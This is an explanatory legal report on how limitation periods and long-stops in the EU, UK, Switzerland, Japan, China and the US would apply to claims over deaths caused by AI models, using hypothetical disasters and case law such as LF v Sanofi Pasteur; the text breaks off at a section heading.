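# Time limits on legal claims for deaths and disasters caused by AI

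## How time limits on legal claims work, and when AI harms run past them

A time limit on a legal claim sets how long after an event someone can go to court over it. Nearly every legal system has such limits for civil suits, and most have them for crimes too. A judge will normally dismiss a late claim, however strong it is. These limits raise the question of how long the company that made an AI system should remain answerable if the system kills many people.

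Courts are already hearing cases about AI and individual deaths. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article on suing AI developers for injuries, Ramakrishnan lists a first group of American suits over general-purpose models and notes allegations that chatbots induced suicides. After such a death, the family can often tell soon whom it blames. A disaster that kills hundreds may be harder to trace, and it may come long after the model's release. In this report, the liability window is the period during which a developer can still be sued or prosecuted over a given product or act. A window with no final date is open-ended.

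### The two clocks

The limitation period (in the United States, the statute of limitations) is the time within which a claimant must file. It usually runs from the injury, or from the day the claimant learned of it. The long-stop is a final deadline that applies regardless of what the victim knew. American lawyers call it a statute of repose, and EU law now calls it an expiry period. It usually runs from something the defendant did, such as selling a product or releasing software.

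*The Difference Between Statutes of Limitations and Statutes of Repose* (Claims Journal, 2024) gives the example of a homeowner who might have four years to sue, while the long-stop runs from "substantial completion", which in most US states means the day the house is fit for its purpose. Suppose a builder finishes a house in 2010 with a badly anchored balcony, and the long-stop is ten years. If the owner sees the balcony sagging in 2013, the four years start then and end in 2017, so a suit in 2018 is too late even though the long-stop has two years left. If the balcony looks sound until it collapses in 2021, even a suit filed the next day is too late, because the long-stop ended in 2020, before the owner had any reason to sue.

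Legislatures and courts soften the limitation period with the discovery rule and tolling. The discovery rule starts the period only when the claimant knew, or should have known, certain facts. Tolling pauses it, for example while the claimant is a child. Neither usually works against a long-stop. The US Supreme Court took that view in a case about a securities offering, which Justia's *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. ANZ Securities, Inc* (2017) summarises. The three-year long-stop ran from the offering and allowed no tolling on grounds of fairness, and a class action that others had filed in time did not save a member's later suit. After a mass disaster, the rule on class actions could bar many families' claims, since many would wait to see how a joint case went before filing their own. Tolling may hold back the limitation period until an orphaned two-year-old turns eighteen,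 but a ten-year long-stop that was already running when the parents died will end before the child is twelve. The usual way to reopen expired claims is for a legislature to pass a revival law.

A wrongful death claim is a suit by the victim's family, or by the estate on the family's behalf, for the losses the death caused them. The time limit commonly runs from the death rather than the original injury. In some legal systems, though, the family's claim fails if the victim's own time limit for suing expired before the death, which matters most when the victim was ill for years.

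### Damages, fines and prosecutions

This section has so far covered claims for compensation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compensation from the penalties a company faces for breaking a safety rule, which are regulatory fines and, in egregious cases, criminal sanctions. These penalties have their own time limits because different events trigger them.

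A regulator's fine is a penalty for the breach itself, so the time limit generally runs from the breach, whether or not it hurt anyone. If a developer skips a compulsory safety test in 2027 and the untested model kills someone in 2034, the regulator may be out of time to fine the developer, while the time limit on the family's claim would only be starting. Homicide differs from a regulatory breach because the offence is not complete until somebody dies. Many legal systems set no time limit for murder, but a developer's managers are more likely to be charged with some form of killing by carelessness, which often does have one.

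Lawmakers can combine these time limits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would let victims sue the largest developers for damages and let a state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap per violation where the harm disrupts critical infrastructure. All of these actions would have to be brought within six years of the day someone discovered the injury or reasonably should have.

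### Sudden disasters

Suppose an AI agent that runs the controls of a chemical plant vents toxic gas over a town. The deaths themselves would not call for a discovery rule, because people would know who died and when. The cause would be harder to establish. Investigators may spend years working out whether the fault lay with a valve, a careless operator or the model, and then whether it lay with the company that trained the model or the one that adapted it. Victims of smaller harms may never learn that AI was involved, as in van der Merwe and colleagues' example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login.

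So it matters which facts start the limitation period. In the Future of Life Institute bill, it starts on discovery of the injury. Under US senators Durbin and Hawley's federal bill, summarised section by section in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the four-year period starts only when the claimant discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), requires knowledge of the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible.

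A developer might release a model in January 2027 that causes a disaster in 2031, and an inquiry might trace the deaths to the model only in 2038. Read literally, the Future of Life Institute's six-year limit would have expired in 2037, though a court might well read "injury" to include its cause. Durbin and Hawley's four-year limit would run until 2042, and they mention no long-stop in their summary. In the EU, the three-year limitation period would have barely begun, but the families would still be too late because the ten-year long-stop, counted from the model's release, would have ended in January 2037.

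The long-stop can even end before anybody dies. The EU directive extends it from ten years to 25, but only for people who could not sue within ten because of "the latency of a personal injury". If a flaw goes unnoticed in a model for eleven years and then kills people in an afternoon, the flaw was latent but the injuries were not, so the extension does not appear to cover them. This may be unlikely with a chatbot, since developers replace their leading models so quickly, but models inside industrial equipment could stay in service for much longer.

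A change to a product after its release starts a new long-stop if it is a substantial modification, meaning it is large enough for the law to treat the result as a new product. In the European Union, a software update or an AI system's own continued learning can qualify, while ordinary updates leave the old date in place. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the risk. A developer whose first risk assessment predicted that the model would gain new abilities could therefore argue that gaining them did not restart the long-stop.

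### Slow harm

Latent harm is injury whose symptoms appear long after the exposure that caused it. An AI system might cause it by misjudging a drug's toxicity or by letting a contaminant through a water plant for years. A discovery rule solves most of the problem with the limitation period, because the period doesn't start until symptoms appear, but the long-stop runs whether or not they have appeared.

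In a French case, the claimant, LF, received a Sanofi Pasteur vaccine in March 2003, began to feel ill in 2004 and learned in 2008 that she had a muscle disease, macrophagic myofasciitis. An expert procedure ended in 2016 with a finding that causation could not be established (Dilworth, 2026, *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*). She sued in June 2020, seventeen years after the injection. The French courts disagreed about when the time limit starts to run for an illness that keeps changing, and they sent the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

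The Court's Advocate General, an independent adviser, largely sided with LF. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for Vaccines* (2025), the adviser proposed that the limitation period should begin only once the illness had stabilised. The adviser also found that a ten-year long-stop denied people whose illness was still developing an effective remedy if it made no exception for them. The judges disagreed on both points in March 2026. According to the Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), the three-year limitation period starts when the damage has definitively become apparent and the claimant knows, or should know, of the defect and the producer. The judges upheld the long-stop, in part because the damage from a progressive illness is likely to appear within ten years.

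That was true of LF, who was diagnosed after five years, but it would not be true of a cancer that takes twenty years to appear. The 25-year extension in the new directive exists for such cases. Her harder problem was proving the cause, and AI could add another cause to trace. A patient may learn first that she has a tumour, later that a drug caused it, and later still that the drug passed its early checks because a model misjudged it. The deadlines can also differ between defendants. If a developer releases the model in 2027 and the drug reaches patients in 2035, a ten-year long-stop gives them until 2037 to sue the developer and until 2045 to sue the drug company.

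### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that others can run and alter it and the developer cannot recall it. The long-stop is again the most important time limit, and it may start earlier for an open-weight model than for one that the developer runs on its own servers. In the Supreme Court's securities case, the long-stop ran from the defendant's last culpable act. A company that still serves a dangerous model to customers arguably commits a new act each day, but a company that published the weights and did nothing further may have committed its last act when it published them, even though people keep using copies for years.

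The Future of Life Institute bill makes this cut-off explicit. A developer that releases a model's weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including the deaths of 100 or more people, from any use of the model or its descendants, if the harm occurs within five years of release. The limit applies to the date of the harm, not the date of the suit, so families of people who die in year four can still sue in year nine, but families of people who die in year six have no claim under the bill. The bill sets no such limit for models that stay under the developer's control, so liability ends sooner for released weights, even though their release cannot be reversed.

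Under the EU directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the new version, and a new long-stop starts for that version. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, makes it harder for the original developer to avoid liability because someone else altered its model. Routine fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) does not count as "substantial alteration", nor does any change that the developer knew or should have known the release would enable. The developer must also prove that the alteration caused the harm. People strip the safety training out of published models by fine-tuning them, and developers know this, so a developer would struggle to avoid liability for harm that followed such a change.

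The EU's time limit on product liability claims never starts for some open releases of AI models, because the product liability directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away model weights in the course of its business is probably still covered, because the directive's definition of supply includes free products.

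### Why the answer depends on the kind of claim

The same deaths can support several claims, which can expire on different days. Most of the rules above concern strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Negligence is an older and more general claim, in which the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability claims about products often have a long-stop that negligence claims lack, but some long-stops cover every claim about a product, whatever its legal basis.

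LF's case also depended on this. She had sued on both grounds, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the product rules do not stop an injured person from also claiming under ordinary national fault law. The claim must rest on the producer's wrongful conduct, such as keeping a product on the market after learning that it is unsafe, and not just on the defect. EU Law Analysis (2025), a blog on EU law, had suggested that the question probably came up because French law sets longer time limits for general fault claims, so LF might still have a case after her product claim had expired. The new directive also preserves such national claims.

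The families in the chemical-plant example could therefore still have a claim in 2038, but it would be harder to prove. They would have to show what the developer did wrong before 2027, not just that its model was defective. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should be the main basis of liability for general-purpose models anyway, because it is flexible enough to suit technology with so many uses. If courts and legislatures follow that view, long-stops that cover only strict product claims will bar fewer AI claims.

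Even a claim that survives the time limit can recover no more than the defendant has. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of damages cannot push a company to guard against harms that would create damages greater than its whole value. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes and so is not fully deterred by them. A disaster with thousands of deaths could put some AI developers in that position, however long the time limit for suing.

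## Time limits in Europe, the United Kingdom and East Asia

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on defective products and, from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies only to strict liability. National law still governs fault claims, which allege that a developer was careless. The final deadline for these claims after a death can be twenty or thirty years, and some countries have none.

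### The new EU directive

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to any product that is first put on the EU market or into use there on or after that day. Under the original wording, a product launched on 9 December itself fell under neither set of rules, because the new rules covered only products launched after that date and the 1985 rules only those launched before it. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

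A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, which has a ten-year long-stop and no exception for latent injury. That directive defines a product as a movable thing, and lawyers have long disputed whether this includes software. The preamble to the new directive resolves the dispute for later releases by treating software as a product whether people install it, download it or reach it over the internet. Eversheds Sutherland, in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), expects the two regimes to run side by side for a time. A substantial modification after the changeover may move an older product into the new regime, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

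The three-year limitation period cannot start until the victim knows, or should know, which company is liable, so it can start on different days for different defendants. In the chemical-plant example, the families might learn in 2032 that the control software was faulty and who sold it, but learn only in 2038 who trained the model inside it. National tolling rules still apply to this period, so a country that pauses it for children can continue to do so.

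The ten-year long-stop runs from the product's first day on the EU market or in use. For cars, that day is easy to identify because the manufacturer places each one on the market separately. The manufacturer of a car sold in 2035 can be liable until 2045, even if the design dates from 2027. The start date is less clear for software, which isn't sold in separate units like cars. Someone who first subscribes in 2035 to a model launched in 2027 could argue that the ten years began with their subscription, while the developer would point to the directive's definition, which refers to the first time a product becomes available. No court has decided which date applies.

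The rule that ordinary updates do not restart the ten years fits poorly with another part of the directive. That part makes a manufacturer liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates that safety requires, as long as the product remains under its control. A developer that ships a defective but ordinary update in year nine is therefore liable for the harm it causes, yet anyone injured has at most a year to sue.

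A different gap in liability can open when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. Suppose a company heavily retrains a 2027 open-weight model in 2035 and sells the new version, which kills people in 2038. The company counts as the manufacturer, but it escapes liability if it proves that the defect lies in a part its changes did not affect. The original developer will argue that its own ten-year period ended in 2037. The victims' best reply is that retraining usually adjusts parameters throughout a neural network, so the company may struggle to show that any part of the model was unaffected.

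Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that it would be unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable forever, because products age and safety standards rise. They allowed the 25-year long-stop only for people whose symptoms emerge slowly, which excludes sudden deaths.

The rule can give victims of the same accident very different deadlines. If a model releases toxic gas nine years after its launch, the families of the people who die that day have one year to sue. A survivor who develops lung disease fourteen years after the accident has two years to sue.

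Even a claim brought in time can fail if the manufacturer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the science of the day, when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. A developer that still runs a 2027 model on its own servers in 2033 must therefore answer for defects that could have been discovered by 2033. A developer that published the weights in 2027 can argue that its control ended then, although the directive also counts the ability to supply updates as control. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and may exclude it for further categories of product if they can justify doing so.

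Member states cannot change the time limits, because they may not keep or adopt rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's unless it allows them to. A parliament that wanted liability with no time limit for deaths caused by AI would have to base it on something other than a product defect, such as fault, because the directive does not govern those claims.

Many countries have been slow to legislate. By June 2026, Jones Day counted published drafts in ten member states, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and an adopted law only in Hungary. The German cabinet had approved its bill in December 2025 and sent it to parliament, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*. More countries may have adopted laws since June, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not published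 a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the 9 December deadline.

If a country is late in passing the law a directive requires, its courts cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. If that is not enough, the victim's remaining option is to sue the state for failing to legislate. The EU's Court of Justice established that right in 1991, in *Francovich v Italy*.

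### LF v Sanofi Pasteur

The 1985 directive still governs all products launched before the changeover, so the Court of Justice's judgment of 26 March 2026 in LF's case will matter for years. LF, a Frenchwoman, sued Sanofi Pasteur over a vaccine she received in 2003. After a muscle biopsy in 2008, doctors attributed her symptoms to one of the vaccine's ingredients. France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, sent her case to the Court of Appeal in Rouen in July 2023, and in April 2024 the Rouen court referred three questions to the Court of Justice.

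The Rouen judges asked whether she could bring a fault claim alongside her product claim, on the ground that the manufacturer had kept the vaccine on sale knowing of a defect or had neglected its duty of care about the risks. They also asked whether the ten-year long-stop violated the right to a court under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Their other question was whether the three-year period starts once the victim knows of the damage, "regardless of its subsequent evolution", as quoted in Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

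LF won on the first question and lost on the others. The court upheld the ten-year long-stop and ruled that the three-year period did not wait for her illness to stabilise. She sued in June 2020. The ten years had ended by 2013, and the three years would have ended in 2019 even if they had started only when the expert procedure closed in 2016. To avoid both limits, she needed the court to accept the Advocate General's view on both points.

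According to EU Law Analysis, even the Advocate General would have set the long-stop aside only for people who could not fully assess a progressive disease in time to sue. McCann FitzGerald's *When does the Clock Start?* presents the new directive's extension of the long-stop to 25 years as the answer to concerns about illnesses that appear late. That extension would probably not have helped LF, whose injury was not latent, and the new directive makes no exception for an illness that keeps changing.

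Fault claims can outlast the ten-year long-stop in the 1985 directive because it extinguishes only the rights that the directive itself confers. The directive also preserves a victim's rights under other national rules on liability. In *González Sánchez* (2002), the Court of Justice held that those rules must rest on a different basis, such as fault.

Such a claim requires wrongdoing, which for an AI developer might mean ignoring reports of dangerous behaviour or continuing to sell access to a model after the developer's own tests revealed a flaw. This often happens after release, so the evidence is likely to be in the developer's internal messages, not in the model.

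### Fault claims under national law

Under Article 2226 of the French Civil Code, a person with a bodily injury has ten years to sue from the day the injury stabilises, and France's general twenty-year long-stop does not apply. If LF's illness has never stabilised, the ten years for her fault claim may not have started. For a bereaved family, the ten years normally run from the death, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

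Section 199 of Germany's Civil Code starts a three-year limitation period at the end of the year in which the claimant learned the relevant facts and who was responsible, or failed to learn them through gross negligence. For loss of life or health, the long-stop is thirty years from the act or breach of duty that caused the harm. In the chemical-plant example, the strict-liability claim ends in January 2037, but a family that learns the cause in 2038 can bring a fault-based claim until the end of 2041.

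The thirty years can also start later than the release. German courts require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and warn of new dangers, so a failure to warn in 2034 is a new breach with its own thirty years. In 1986, the Federal Court of Justice held that this duty can cover accessories made by other companies, in a case where a rider had died on a Honda motorcycle that another firm's handlebar fairing made unstable at speed. A victim of a modified open-weight model could cite that case, but a developer may find it harder to warn users than a motorcycle maker, which can write to its dealers, because it may not know who holds copies of its weights.

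The Netherlands has no long-stop for injury and death claims arising from events since February 2004. These claims expire only five years after the claimant learned of both the damage and the person liable. Dutch lawmakers removed the long-stop after asbestos victims lost claims to a thirty-year limit before they fell ill. A Dutch family could in principle sue an AI developer for carelessness fifty years after a model's release, though its strict liability claim over the same death would have expired after ten.

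Under an EU regulation known as Rome II, a product claim normally follows the law of the country where the victim lives, including its time limits, provided the product was on sale there. A developer in Dublin or San Francisco whose model kills people across the EU could therefore face different deadlines for victims from different countries. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault claims over AI, which it withdrew in 2025. The proposal concerned evidence and the burden of proof and would not have changed national time limits.

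### Howald Moor and the Swiss reform

Switzerland, which is outside the EU but bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, lost the leading case on whether a time limit can violate the right to a court. Hans Moor, a machine fitter, worked with asbestos in the 1960s and 1970s. In May 2004 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, typically decades after exposure. He sued his employer in October 2005 and died the next month, and his two daughters continued the case. Swiss law gave him ten years to sue from the employer's breach of duty, so the courts held that his claim had expired long before he became ill. His widow, Renate Howald Moor, lost a separate claim against the national accident insurer for the same reason.

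The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the family in March 2014, by six votes to one, in *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland*. The judges accepted that time limits serve legitimate aims, including legal certainty and protection from stale claims. But they held that a court should take it into account when calculating the time limit if science shows that a person could not have known they had a disease. They found that a rule that systematically ended asbestos victims' claims before the victims could know of their illness deprived them of access to a court.

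The same court had upheld a final deadline in 1996, in *Stubbings and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The claimants alleged childhood abuse, and the judges found it fair that English law gave them six years from their eighteenth birthday, with no possibility of extension. The objection in Moor's case was therefore that he never had a day on which he could have sued, not that long-stops are unfair in themselves. The family of someone who dies suddenly, eleven years after a model's release, is in a similar position, because no claim exists until the death. But the judges in Moor's case tied their reasoning to disease, and a government could reply that most national laws still allow a fault claim. No AI case has tested the argument.

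The Swiss parliament changed the law in 2018, with effect from January 2020. Claims over death or bodily injury now expire three years after the claimant learns of the harm and the person liable, or twenty years after the harmful conduct occurred or ceased. The government had proposed thirty years. A twenty-year limit would still have barred Moor's claim, because his exposure ended more than twenty-five years before he sued. Even Germany's thirty-year limit would have covered only his exposure after 1975. The reform did not revive expired claims or change the ten-year long-stop in Switzerland's product liability act. Instead, industry and other contributors paid into a compensation fund for asbestos victims.

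In February 2024, the European Court of Human Rights again found a violation in a Swiss asbestos case. Marcel Jann grew up beside an asbestos-cement factory, moved away in 1972, and died of mesothelioma in 2006. The Swiss courts had again counted the ten-year limit from the exposure. Under the reformed twenty-year limit, his time to sue would still have ended in 1992, twelve years before his diagnosis. A future claimant whose disease develops as slowly could bring the same complaint against the new limit.

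### The United Kingdom

Great Britain did not adopt the new EU directive and still applies the 1985 rules through the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Northern Ireland must implement the new directive, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary. Once it does, a patient in Belfast with a latent injury will have up to 25 years to bring a strict liability claim, compared with ten years for a patient in Liverpool.

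The British long-stop, in section 11A(3) of the Limitation Act 1980, ends a strict liability claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 ten years after the producer supplied the product. Courts cannot extend it. The 1987 act covers goods and electricity, so a model that people reach only through a website probably falls outside it.

England and Wales set no absolute deadline (long-stop) for negligence claims over injury or death. The claimant has three years from the injury or from the date of knowledge. That date is the day they knew, or should have known, that the injury was significant, that the defendant's conduct caused it and who the defendant was. A bereaved family has three years from the death or from its own date of knowledge. A judge may allow a late claim after weighing the reasons for the delay, the state of the evidence and fairness to each side. The family of someone a chatbot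 harmed in 2027 could still ask a judge in 2050 to hear a negligence claim, though the judge might well refuse.

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), which represents claimants' lawyers, has complained about this contrast and wants the long-stop removed. It points out that mesothelioma can take up to thirty years to appear, and that courts can extend time in some other areas of law but never in product liability. A contributor to Chambers and Partners' guide argues for a middle course, a 25-year long-stop, which would keep a final date without excluding people whose injuries appear late.

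In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, asked whether the ten-year long-stop was too short for latent harm and whether it causes difficulties for products that change through repeated updates, such as some software. It opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, and its *Product liability* page lists the provisional proposals. Software and AI systems would count as products however people receive them. A substantial modification by a producer would reset the long-stop, which would be extended to 25 years for latent harm only.

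Updates complicate the British ten-year long-stop, which runs from the day of supply, because a developer may change an online model every few weeks. If every update counted as a new supply, the deadline would never arrive for a product in active use. If no update counted, a court in 2037 could dismiss a claim over a system that no longer resembled anything the developer had supplied in 2027. Restarting the ten years only after large changes would avoid both results, but the deadline would then depend on how large a change was. To argue that point, a claimant would need evidence of how the old and new versions behaved, which they are unlikely to have.

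According to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), the Commission's proposals differ from the EU's rules in some details. They would set specific criteria for bringing a latent injury claim, which the EU directive lacks. They would also let courts substitute a defendant after the long-stop has passed, including within a corporate group, if the claimant had described the right defendant but used the wrong name.

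A vaccine case limited British judges' freedom to substitute a defendant after the ten-year limit. A child suffered brain damage after a vaccination in 1992, and the family sued the vaccine's British distributor in 2000. They sued the French manufacturer only in October 2002, a few weeks after the ten-year limit for claims against it had passed. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that a national court could not substitute the manufacturer as defendant after the limit, unless the manufacturer had in practice decided when its subsidiary put the product on the market. The UK Supreme Court dismissed the claim the following year. A family suing over an AI system could easily sue the wrong company too, since one company in a group may train the model while another signs the contracts with customers.

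The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

### Japan and China

Japan has relaxed its final deadlines for harm that takes a long time to appear. Its Civil Code gives a claimant five years to sue over death or injury from the day they learn of the harm and who caused it, with a final deadline twenty years after the wrongful act. In 2004, in a case about miners with lung disease, the Supreme Court held that where harm by its nature appears long after the act, the twenty years run from when the harm appears. The final deadline under Japan's product liability law is ten years from delivery, but for substances that build up in the body and illnesses with a latent period, the ten years start when the damage occurs. South Korea's product liability law has a similar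 exception. A cancer that emerges thirty years after exposure could therefore still support a claim in either country, after the EU's 25-year limit had passed.

Like the EU rules, the Japanese exception does not cover sudden deaths from old products. If a robot with a flawed model kills someone twelve years after delivery, the injury is not latent, so the family must rely on the Civil Code and prove fault. Families would often have to do that anyway, because Japan's product liability law covers only movable goods, which include a robot with its software but probably not a model that runs online.

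The Supreme Court went further on 3 July 2024, in suits by people whom the state had sterilised under a eugenics law in force from 1948 to 1996. Many of the operations were more than fifty years old. In 1989 the court had ruled that a claim ended automatically after twenty years, so a judge could not consider whether it was unfair for the defendant to rely on the limit. The full court overruled that decision, found the eugenics law unconstitutional, and held that letting the state escape liability because of the passage of time would be intolerably contrary to justice and fairness. Parliament passed a compensation law that October.

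It is unclear how far this helps victims of private companies, because the state had written the law, promoted the operations and insisted for decades that they had been lawful, and no AI developer has a comparable history. But the ruling made it possible for claimants to argue that a defendant is abusing its rights by relying on the deadline. A reform in force since 2020 had already moved the law in that direction by reclassifying the twenty years as an ordinary time limit, to which such arguments apply. An obvious use of the argument would be against a developer that had hidden test results showing that its model was dangerous.

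Article 188 of China's Civil Code sets a three-year limitation period from the day the claimant knew, or should have known, of the harm and who was responsible. It also sets a twenty-year long-stop. Unlike most long-stops, this one runs from the harm rather than the defendant's act, and a court can extend it in special circumstances. If a model released in 2027 caused a disaster in 2060, the long-stop would expire in 2080 unless a court extended it.

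China's Product Quality Law gives claimants two years from the date of knowledge, which conflicts with the Civil Code's three. It also ends claims ten years after the first consumer received the product, unless the product's stated period of safe use is still running. This law may not cover AI models. In a case about a chatbot's false answer, reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service, not a product, and required proof of fault. Treating AI as a service makes claims harder to win but removes the ten-year limit.

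### Fines and prosecutions

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act as adopted in 2024 sets no limitation period for those fines, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission five years from the infringement, or from the end of a continuing one. The AI Act leaves the detailed procedure for fines to further Commission rules, which could set a limitation period.

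Even without a time limit, the Commission could not delay a fine indefinitely, because the Court of Justice held in the dyestuffs cartel cases of 1972 that legal certainty prevents this. The Court did not say how long a delay would be too long. National authorities impose most of the AI Act's other fines, including those on providers of high-risk systems, and national law generally sets the time limit. In Germany, the general limit for serious administrative offences is three years from the end of the offence. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years, so German authorities could run out of time to fine a provider long before that period ends.

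Prosecutors often have longer, because in many countries their time limit runs from the death. England has no time limit for manslaughter, including corporate manslaughter, for which a court can fine a company whose gross management failures killed someone. Germany has no limit for murder and a five-year limit for negligent homicide, which runs from the death. In Japan, prosecutors have ten years for professional negligence that causes death. The country's Supreme Court decided in 1988 that this period starts with the death. The case was against managers whose factory had discharged mercury into the sea at Minamata around 1959, and one victim, poisoned before birth, had died in 1973.

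Swiss courts take the opposite view. In 2008, in another asbestos case, the Federal Supreme Court held that the time limit for prosecuting negligent homicide runs from the careless conduct. If a manager's carelessness takes decades to kill someone, the time limit may expire before the victim dies.

### The limits side by side

The last column applies each country's fault rules to the chemical-plant example. It assumes that the developer's last careless act was the release in January 2027, that the deaths occurred in 2031 and that the families could not have learned of the model's role before 2038. Where strict liability rules cover the model, a ten-year long-stop from release would have ended the strict claim in 2037.

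| Legal system | Strict product claim | Longer long-stop for latent injury | Fault claim over a death | Last date for the families' fault claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | 3 years from knowledge; long-stop 10 years from launch | 25 years | Left to national law | Depends on the country |
| France | As EU | As EU | 10 years from the death; no long-stop | 2041 |
| Germany | As EU | As EU | 3 years from the end of the year of knowledge; long-stop 30 years from the act | End of 2041 |
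| Netherlands | As EU | As EU | 5 years from knowledge; no long-stop | 2043 |
| Switzerland | 3 years from knowledge; long-stop 10 years | None | 3 years from knowledge; long-stop 20 years from the conduct | 2041 |
| England and Wales, now | 3 years from knowledge; long-stop 10 years from supply | None | 3 years from the death or knowledge; no long-stop | 2041, or later with a judge's permission |
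| England and Wales, Law Commission proposal | Long-stop 10 years, reset by a substantial modification | 25 years | Not part of the proposal | As now |
| Japan | 5 years from knowledge for death or injury; long-stop 10 years from delivery | 10 years from the appearance of the harm | 5 years from knowledge; long-stop 20 years from the act | 2043 |
| China | 2 years from knowledge; long-stop 10 years from delivery, or the stated period of safe use if longer | None | 3 years from knowledge; long-stop 20 years from the harm, which a court can extend | 2041 |

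## Time limits in United States law and in proposed AI liability laws

In the United States, each state sets time limits for claims under its own law, including claims over deaths, and Congress sets limits for federal claims and penalties. Legislators wrote nearly all of these limits before anyone was selling AI models, so courts have to apply them to situations they weren't written for. A few of the AI liability bills of 2025 and 2026 would set their own deadlines. Others would create new claims but leave the existing deadlines in place.

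### State deadlines for injury and death

The time limit for injury claims ranges from one year in Tennessee to six in Maine, and most states allow two or three. California and Texas both allow two years for injury and death claims, but they differ greatly in how they treat families who learn the cause late.

Under California's discovery rule, the two-year limit starts when the claimant suspects, or has reason to suspect, that wrongdoing caused the harm, even if the claimant doesn't know who was responsible. In *Norgart v. Upjohn* (1999), a couple sued the manufacturer of the sleeping pill Halcion six years after their daughter killed herself with an overdose that included it. The California Supreme Court held that they sued too late because they had reason to suspect wrongdoing soon after she died.

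The same court was more generous in *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005). A patient had sued her surgeon and learned only during that case that a surgical stapler might have malfunctioned. The court let her pursue the stapler's manufacturer, since a reasonable investigation might not have revealed that claim any earlier. Families in the chemical-plant example could use *Fox* to argue that the two-year limit for suing the model's developer began only in 2038, when the inquiry identified the model. California also lets people sue unnamed defendants, under names such as "Doe 1", and gives them three years to identify and serve those defendants. A cautious lawyer would file a Doe suit within two years of the disaster and not rely on *Fox*.

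In Texas, the two-year limit for wrongful death claims starts on the day of the death. The state's Supreme Court refused to apply a discovery rule in *Moreno v. Sterling Drug* (1990), where parents sued over their child's death from Reye's syndrome, a rare childhood illness that they later linked to aspirin. The chemical-plant families would therefore have had to sue by 2033, five years before anyone knew that the model had caused the deaths. Both states pause the period for children.

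Suing in the developer's home state rarely avoids a short deadline. Many leading developers are based in California, but California's courts refuse most claims that arose in another state and have expired under that state's law. The main exception is for California citizens who have held the claim since it arose.

### Long-stops for products

Roughly twenty states have some kind of long-stop for product claims. It is ten years in Indiana and Ohio, twelve in North Carolina, and fifteen in Texas and Iowa. Washington law only presumes, after twelve years, that a product has outlived its useful safe life, and the claimant may prove otherwise. California, New York and Pennsylvania have no general long-stop for products. The supreme courts of Arizona, New Hampshire and Rhode Island struck theirs down under their state constitutions.

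These laws also differ in the claims they cover and the exceptions they make. Illinois's long-stop applies only to strict liability, so a negligence claim over the same product can still be brought after it expires. Texas's applies to any claim that a defective product caused harm, including negligence, but makes an exception for diseases whose symptoms appear after the fifteen years if the exposure happened within them. In Indiana, someone injured shortly before the deadline, in the ninth or tenth year after delivery, still gets the full two years to sue, a protection the EU directive lacks.

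These rules are hard to apply to software. The Illinois period runs from the first sale, lease or delivery of the "product unit" that caused the injury, but a model that millions of people use through a website has no units. The Texas period runs from the defendant's sale of the product. A developer that gives its weights away may not have sold anything, so a court might have to decide whether the fifteen-year period ever began.

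Claimants' lawyers want courts to treat AI systems as products because that makes strict liability possible. In a state like Texas, however, treating a model as a product also subjects every claim about its defects to the long-stop, which does not apply to services. California claimants do not face this trade-off.

### CTS Corp. v. Waldburger

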